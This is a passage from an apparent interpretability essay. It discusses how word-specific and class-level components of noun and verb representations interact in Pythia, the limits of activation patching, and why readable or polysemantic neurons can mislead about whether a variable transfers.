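An interaction like this could come from the particular sentences in which the words happened to appear. To deal with random variation, Houghton and colleagues split each word's occurrences into two halves and counted only what the halves had in common. In simulated data with a true interaction of 20%, the method still returned 20% when the variation between contexts was fifty times that between words and classes. Splitting can't remove systematic differences, such as "walk" usually following "a" as a noun and "to" as a verb,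 because they appear in both halves. In a separate check for such carry-over, the surrounding context accounted for only a small fraction of the interaction in the deepest layer.

The interaction also contains information about class. With the part for the word and the direction that all words share removed, a probe could still distinguish a word's noun uses from its verb uses with 94% accuracy in the largest Pythia model (chance is 50%). Some interaction may come from the architecture. Small non-linear networks trained on an artificial language without any interaction developed one in 45% of runs, compared with 5% expected by chance, though the interaction was typically below 1%.

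In the step from noun to verb, the part for the word cancels, which leaves the class part and the interaction. Based on the ranges in the table, the class part, which all words share, accounts for between 14% and 45% of the step's average squared length. For subjects and objects, it accounts for between 35% and 69%. Because the interaction is larger than the class part for nouns and verbs, a difference patch that adds one word's step to another word would leave an error that is typically longer than the step itself.

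Such a patch might still work if later layers depend mostly on the shared direction, but Houghton and colleagues did no patching. Part of the interaction may also simply reflect upcoming words, since a state near the output largely encodes what comes next, and the words that follow "a walk" differ from those that follow "to walk" in ways specific to "walk". Moving the step from one word to another in a middle layer would show whether the model needs the word-specific part to treat a word as a verb.

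### What a readable neuron tells us about transfer

A network could pass every test for readable neurons and still be thoroughly entangled. In the code with one neuron for each coloured shape, every neuron fires rarely, has one job and fits a short description. Similarly, the heads in Pythia that retrieve the city only in stories set in Cusco have a job that is easy to describe but too narrow to transfer.

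Conversely, neurons that look like mixtures can carry a variable that transfers perfectly, as in Geiger and colleagues' network with a 20-degree rotation. Llama's addition neurons are a more realistic example. A neuron that tracks the last digit of a sum responds to questions about months, weekdays and hours as well as plain arithmetic. Someone who looked only at the texts that activate it might call it polysemantic, but patching shows that the model uses the sum in the same way in all of them. This supports Goodfire's decision to classify neurons by their connections rather than by the texts that activate them.

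A further difficulty is that a neuron can have several modes. Tigges and colleagues describe a Colorado neuron with a rare second mode for tornadoes. If it fires with the same sign in both modes, it adds the same vector to the stream, and later components can distinguish the two only through other neurons. Patching this neuron alone from a text about tornadoes into one about Denver would then strengthen "Colorado". To move "tornado", a researcher would also have to patch the accompanying neurons, and could use modes found by tracing connections to choose which ones.
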